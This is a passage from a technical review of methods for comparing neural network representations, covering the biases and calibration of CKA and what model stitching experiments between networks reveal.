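CKA can also fall sharply when almost nothing has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2023), Davari, Horoi and colleagues analysed CKA's sensitivity to outliers and to transformations that leave classes as easy to separate as before, such as shifting the hidden outputs for a subset of the inputs. They also altered networks' representations so that the CKA value changed while the networks behaved much the same. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial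 Neural Networks* (2024) summarises this work and two 2022 papers by the same group.

A single neuron's response to one image can make CKA low even when two layers are otherwise identical. Suppose a layer has 512 directions of equal variance over 10,000 images. We copy it and add one neuron that responds to only one image, with an output 50 times the typical length of the original layer's output vector. The next layer can ignore this neuron by giving it a weight of zero. CKA between the original and the copy is then about 0.18, because the outlier dominates the copy's table of dot products. R²_CCA is still 1, and the subspace match is 1,024/1,025.

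Noise can have a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that CKA between a representation and a copy with strong noise spread over many neurons falls to at most about √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the original and P is the number of inputs. For ten dimensions and 10,000 inputs, this is about 0.03, even though the copy still contains the original signal.

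A high CKA shows that two layers have similar strongest directions, which may be a small part of what they encode, while a low CKA may mean only that one layer has a strong direction that the other lacks.

### Chance similarity in wide layers

Unrelated layers don't have a CKA of zero, either. If two layers each have n neurons with independent random outputs on d inputs, their expected CKA is about

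n / (n + d).

With 512 neurons, this is 0.05 for 10,000 inputs, 0.34 for 1,000 and 0.5 for 512. It approaches 1 when there are many more neurons than inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures* attributes much of this bias to the diagonal of each table, which holds each input's similarity to itself. Leaving out the diagonal gives a corrected score that can range from −1 to 1.

Even then, the estimate needs enough inputs to be stable. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) varied the number of ImageNet photographs used to compare image models. Linear CKA became stable at about 10,000 images, while CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends on fine detail among close neighbours, needed 30,000.

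Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no correction can remove the bias entirely. An estimator is unbiased if its average over random samples equals the true value, and CKA has no such estimator when we sample both inputs and neurons. The squared distance between the two tables of dot products does have one, after we divide each table by its number of neurons. If M is the number of inputs and N_A and N_B are the numbers of sampled neurons, the variance of this estimator is at most proportional to

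D²ε + ε², where ε = 1/M + 1/N_A + 1/N_B

and D is the true distance. More inputs therefore stop helping once the number of neurons is the bottleneck. That is a serious limit in brain recordings, which capture only a few of the neurons, but less so in artificial networks, where we can record them all. Unlike CKA, the distance changes when we rescale a layer.

Xiong and colleagues point out that Gröger and colleagues' shuffling method doesn't correct the bias from sampling only some of the inputs or neurons.

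### What survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues tested the Platonic Representation Hypothesis by comparing 12 language models with 17 image models (204 pairs) on 1,024 images and their captions. For each pair of models, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers. Layers had up to eight times as many neurons as there were inputs. Two layers of that width would have a CKA of about 0.89 even if their outputs were random and independent.

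They then checked how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability, before and after calibration. The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes. It stayed near 0.85 for the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. By chance, this overlap would be about 1% (10/1,023) for any one pair of layers, however wide they are.

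The agreement didn't extend to distances. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which compares distances between close neighbours, showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that the convergence is local.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* accepts the calibration but disputes the emphasis on "local". The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them, so either difference could explain their contrasting results. To separate the two, the paper adds a global score that also ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all the inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the shortest total length, and then counts the links that two models share.

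After calibration, all 204 pairs of models agreed on both neighbours and links more than expected by chance, and both kinds of agreement generally rose with model size. The researchers then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link if its relative length differed between the two models. At one setting, a 10% difference in length reduced the credit to 0.39. At that setting, agreement on neighbours fell to 39% of its original level and agreement on links to 35%. Stricter settings lowered both further and flattened the rise with model size.

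The similarity that remains is mainly in which inputs are grouped together, both locally and across the whole set. The distances between inputs match much less well. These results concern models with different architectures and training data, so they don't overturn the finding that CKA can identify corresponding layers in networks that differ only in their seeds. A chance baseline that depends on width would not single out the corresponding layer.

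Agreement also depends on the training data. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on separate samples of the same task. For linear networks with one hidden layer, they derived the correlation between the two learned representations. If S is the ratio of signal to noise in the training targets and a is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, the correlation is

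S / (S + 1/(a − 1)) when a > 1, and aS / (S + 1/(1 − a)) when a < 1.

With S = 5, the correlation is 0.83 for a = 2 and 0.36 for a = 0.5, but 0 for a = 1, where the network is just flexible enough to fit every example, including the noise.

Umar and Laio found a similar dip under a neighbour-based measure in convolutional networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, and random label errors lowered the agreement. Networks with the same error on new data could differ in how well their representations agreed. Morcos and colleagues had found a much closer link between accuracy and similarity when they varied only network width. Wider networks were more accurate and more alike, and the correlation between accuracy and CCA distance was −0.96.

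Agreement on neighbours is also a much weaker requirement than a subspace match. Suppose one neuron in each network has the following outputs on six images.

| Neuron | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Image 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 100 | 101 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 90 | 91 | 100 | 101 |

Every image has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, and the minimum spanning trees have the same links. But A puts the middle pair of images close to the first pair, and B puts it close to the last pair. CKA is 0.42, and the neurons are at a distance of 0.59 from each other's spans, so they don't match at a tolerance of 0.5. Two networks could group images the same way even though no weighted sum of one network's neurons comes close to reproducing the other's.

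## Testing hidden layers by joining two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another network's hidden layer, which similarity scores can't show. It feeds the outputs of one network's early layers through a small trained map into another network's late layers and measures how much accuracy is lost. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the technique in 2015. In 2021, two groups independently applied it to networks trained from different seeds and reached a far more optimistic conclusion than Wang and colleagues had.

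### How to stitch two networks

To test whether network A can use layer l of network B, we proceed as follows:

1. Train A and B, then freeze all their weights.
2. Run an image through B up to and including layer l.
3. Pass B's hidden outputs through a new layer, the stitch, which has one output for each neuron in A's layer l.
4. Feed the result into A's remaining layers and read off the prediction.
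5. Adjust only the stitch's weights to improve the predictions, then measure accuracy on new images.

The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error rate minus A's. Each output of the stitch is usually a weighted sum of B's neurons plus a constant. In a convolutional layer, the stitch applies the same weights at every position, so it can mix channels but can't move information across the image. The stitch has to be this simple because a more powerful one could learn the task by itself.

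Both stitching and subspace match test what a next layer could get from another network by weighted sums. The stitch turns B's table of hidden outputs, H_B, into H_B M, where M holds the stitch's weights. Stitching only requires that A's later layers give the right answers for some M, whereas subspace match requires weighted sums of B's neurons to come close to each matched neuron in A, and weighted sums of A's neurons to come close to each matched neuron in B.

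For example, in the two networks that add three numbers, each output neuron adds its two inputs, so we can feed B's hidden neurons straight into A's output neuron without changing the result. The penalty is zero in both directions, although the subspace match is 0 at any tolerance below 0.707.

### Small penalties at every layer

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, stitched pairs of networks that had the same architecture but different random starting weights. They tested ResNet-18 at half, normal and double width, ResNet-164, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer, all on CIFAR-10. At every layer they tried, the stitched network's error was at most 3 percentage points higher than that of the original networks. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave similar results.

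Wang and colleagues had also tested ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and found almost no subspace match at most layers. Bansal and colleagues mention that work only as one of two earlier studies with "varied conclusions". Bansal and colleagues conjecture that training the same architecture twice almost always gives networks that we can stitch at every layer, and call the internal representations of such networks essentially equivalent.

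To check that the stitch wasn't learning the task, they joined the early layers of an untrained network to the late layers of a trained one. The penalty was high at later layers but low at the first few, so a successful stitch near the input is weak evidence of shared learning. Letting the stitch combine neighbouring positions, with filters of up to 9 × 9, made little difference.

The same paper gives a reason to prefer stitching to similarity scores. Adding useless neurons to a layer can lower both CKA and subspace match, as in the earlier examples, but a stitch can give those neurons a weight of zero. In one comparison between ordinary and self-supervised training (which learns from images without labels), CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the largest stitching penalty was 3 points.

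### Fitting the stitch to activations or to answers

We can also fit the stitch without using A's final outputs. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of fitting it. Direct matching uses least squares to bring H_B M as close as possible to A's hidden outputs, H_A. Task loss matching starts from that solution and then trains the stitch to make the stitched network's final outputs agree with A's.

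Direct matching is similar to subspace match. The columns of H_B M are the closest vectors in B's span to A's activation vectors, and the remaining errors are the distances that Algorithm 1 compares with the tolerance in its first pass. Unlike subspace match, direct matching has no tolerance, deletes no neurons, and includes a bias in its stitch. On the images used for fitting, it has the same effect as removing the part of A's activations that lies outside the span of B's activation vectors and the constant vector, then running the rest of A on what remains. It therefore tests whether A's output depends on the part of its activity that B can't reproduce.

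At the last hidden layer, it may not need that part at all. Let P be the projection onto B's span, and leave out biases. A's scores are O = H_A W_A, so the stitched network's scores are

P H_A W_A = P O.

If both networks give the same scores, O lies in B's span, so P O = O and the penalty is zero even if no neuron matches. This is not guaranteed for earlier layers, because the layers after them are not linear and can turn a small error into a large one.

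Csiszárik and colleagues tested three convolutional networks: a ten-layer network and ResNet-20, both on CIFAR-10, and Inception V1 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. Task loss matching came close to A's own accuracy on ResNet-20. Direct matching did fairly well at almost every layer of the ten-layer network and in roughly the first half of ResNet-20, but accuracy collapsed at several other layers.

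The exact figures for Inception V1 are percentages of A's accuracy. The last two columns show the results when B was trained on ImageNet instead of CelebA.

| Layer | Other seed, direct | Other seed, task loss | ImageNet network, direct | ImageNet network, task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3b | 98.73 | 99.86 | 95.90 | 99.62 |
| 4c | 99.05 | 99.87 | 95.27 | 98.88 |
| 4e | 98.88 | 100.01 | 94.37 | 98.21 |
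| 5b | 99.92 | 100.08 | 95.57 | 97.02 |

Always giving the more common answer for each label already scores 87.63%, so these figures are less impressive than they look. But the lowest direct result for another seed, 98.73%, still keeps about 90% of A's advantage over that baseline. B's span therefore contains most of what A's later layers need here.

The worst stitches in the study came after the first convolutional layer of ResNet-20, where they still reached 80% of A's accuracy. The layer's small width may be the reason. It has only 16 filters, too few to span the 27 dimensions available before ReLU, so two such layers generally share only five dimensions. A network twice as wide has 32 filters, enough to span all 27, so a linear map could convert one layer into the other exactly. This fits the finding that stitched accuracy rose with width, although width may help for other reasons too.

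Task loss training started from the least-squares solution, so the fit to A's activations could hardly improve, and it got worse as the stitched network's outputs got better. The stitch closest to A's activations therefore isn't the one that best preserves A's answers. When Csiszárik and colleagues restricted the stitch to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, task loss matching again did better than least-squares matching, so the directions with the largest variance were not always the ones the answers depended on.

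They also pushed the stitch's weights towards zero, so that each of A's neurons received input from only a few of B's. Once 80% to 90% of the weights were zero, the accuracy of direct matching dropped sharply, while that of task loss matching fell less. The sharp drop for direct matching agrees with the large simple matches that Wang and colleagues found, because a stitch with few non-zero weights should be enough if small groups of neurons corresponded.

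### Late layers in early positions

Task loss matching can also succeed where it arguably shouldn't. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block of each network to every block of every other. Late layers of B worked in much earlier positions in A, with accuracy near 90%, although the researchers had expected a layer to fit only at about the same depth in the other network. Early layers of B didn't work in late positions, and stitches to or from untrained networks mostly failed.

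Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. Late layers may still contain everything A's early layers would have supplied, or at least everything the classification needs. Or the stitch may give A's later layers input that is quite unlike their usual input but still leads to the right answer. To test the second explanation, which they call "hacking", they compared the stitched activations with A's own, but the result was inconclusive. Stitches trained only to reproduce A's activations gave poor accuracy.

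A stitch could get the right answers without recovering A's representation. Suppose that B's late layer has collapsed, so that all images of a class give the same outputs, and that the ten class averages are linearly independent. In a fully connected network, a linear map can send these averages to any ten vectors. We can therefore choose a map that sends B's average for dogs to A's early activations for one typical dog image, and does the same for the other classes. A's later layers then receive the same input for every dog image. The stitched network is as accurate as B, although its stitched layer contains only the class. A convolutional stitch has less freedom, but it too only has to produce something that A's later layers classify correctly.

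In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found direct evidence of unusual activations. They trained ten copies each of ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. They first checked how often each method rated a layer as most similar to itself, and how often it picked out the corresponding layer in a network trained with another seed.

| Method | Itself, ResNet-18 | Itself, transformer | Other seed, ResNet-18 | Other seed, transformer |
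|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching, accuracy | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, error in activations | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Some of the failures of task loss matching may be near-ties, since many stitches between distant layers had excellent accuracy. But near-ties are also a problem, because we learn little about a pair of layers from a score that is high for almost every pair.

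Balogh and Jelasity then trained detectors to distinguish A's normal activations at a layer from its activations on unrelated images. Most stitches fitted by task loss produced activations that the detectors flagged as abnormal, often with almost no overlap between these and the normal activations. This happened even between corresponding layers in the transformers and towards the end of the ResNets. The exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts. But when direct matching gave high accuracy, the activations looked normal. They therefore recommend direct matching as a measure of similarity.

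### Stitching colours to digits

The networks in these studies had learned from similar images. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that stitching also works between networks that represent quite different things. They trained one network to name the colour of a plain patch and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. They joined the early layers of the colour network to the late layers of the digit network and trained the stitch on plain patches, with each colour standing for a digit. Accuracy was 100% at every layer. The patches contained no shapes, so the stitch can't have recovered information about digit shapes.

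Smith and colleagues also replaced the early layers with artificial activations, which they made by choosing a random vector for each class and adding noise. They fed these through a stitch into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was below 5% at the first two positions, 96.59% at the third and 100% after that. With a simpler digit network, accuracy fell as they added more noise and the clusters for different classes began to overlap. In another experiment, they stitched a digit network to itself so that it classified each digit as the next one, for example a 7 as an 8. This worked best in the later layers.

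Their explanation is that stitching succeeds when the incoming activations form clean clusters, whatever the clusters represent. This fits the later layers well, but it fits less well with the small penalties that Bansal and colleagues found at early layers, where classes usually overlap. The random clusters failed in the first two positions of the ImageNet network even though they separated the classes perfectly.

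Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a control for this. They adjust random noise until B's layer responds to it almost exactly as it does to a real image, though the picture may look nothing like the original. They fit the stitch on such pictures, using A's responses to them as the target, and test it on ordinary images. If A also responds to each picture much as it does to the original, the stitch learns much the same map as before. If A relies on details that don't affect B's layer, the targets are misleading and the stitch fails on ordinary images.

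The effect was large for networks trained on different cues. One network had learned from CIFAR-10 images in which a coloured pixel indicated the class. Under ordinary stitching, its deep layers seemed highly similar to those of a normally trained network, but with the control, agreement soon fell to chance. Agreement also fell faster with depth for a network with another seed than for an exact copy, and faster still for a self-supervised network. So the control detects some difference between seeds that ordinary stitching misses. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of similarity for checking their method.

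The control's result depends on which of A's responses serve as the target. In the networks that add three numbers, A's hidden layer distinguishes e₁ from e₃ and B's doesn't, but A's final output is 1 for both. The control would therefore reveal the difference if the target were A's hidden layer, but not if it were A's final output.

The effect of stitching on accuracy also depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega trained networks to sort the CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes, then stitched the networks and tested the same hidden layers on 20 broader categories. The stitched networks' accuracy relative to the unstitched networks was almost always at least as high on the 20 categories as on the 100 classes, because the stitch had fewer distinctions to preserve. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so it is fairly easy for stitched networks to show only a small loss of accuracy there.

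They also compared stitching with the share of variance that a linear map can explain, across 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. They required both measures to hold in both directions. When the explained share was close to 1, stitching nearly always kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. But stitching often did equally well when the share was low. Successful stitching despite poor linear reconstruction is therefore common, at least among convolutional and fully connected networks.

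### Success and failure where the match is near zero

Suppose networks A and B have almost no subspace match at some hidden layer, but a stitch fitted by task loss works. Then B's layer carries enough information about the answer, in a form that A's later layers can use after a linear map. The low match may still mean that the two layers represent the images differently, as the colour and digit networks did, but it can't mean that B's layer lacks what the task requires.

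How much we can learn from a success also depends on depth. Near the input, even untrained layers can pass the test, and near the output, layers may pass just because their activations cluster by class. Success in the middle is harder to explain in these ways, and Wang and colleagues found the lowest scores there. But late layers also work in middle positions, so even there a small penalty doesn't show that two layers do the same job.

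Success with direct matching is stronger evidence, because it means A still gives the right answers after losing everything in its layer that B can't reproduce. The unmatched activity is then real but mostly unnecessary for the task, and a low subspace match overstates the difference that matters to the output. The results for Inception V1 suggest this, although nobody seems to have measured subspace match on the same pairs of networks.

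Failure is harder to interpret, because a suitable map may exist that training didn't find. For example, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, joined two large image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, after the second of 24 layers, using a small two-layer network as the stitch. Accuracy was 25.1% when they trained the stitch on the task alone, but 51.7% when they first trained it to reproduce SigLIP2's final features and then trained it on the task.

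Mai and colleagues suggest that direct matching can also fail because later layers amplify small mismatches. In the same study, it left only tiny errors at the stitch but much larger differences in the final features, especially when the stitch was near the input. A poor result from direct matching therefore doesn't prove that B's layer lacks anything important. Similarly, a high subspace match at a tolerance of 0.5 doesn't guarantee a working stitch, since up to a quarter of each neuron's squared length may be missing.

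If the stitch fails from several starting points, including the least-squares solution, but the same stitch works when we insert it into A alone, it would be reasonable to conclude that B's layer lacks something A's later layers need, or holds it in a form that a linear map can't extract. That would be good evidence that the networks had learned different things. But for convolutional networks that differ only in their seeds, Csiszárik and colleagues stitched every pair they tried, and Bansal and colleagues report small penalties.
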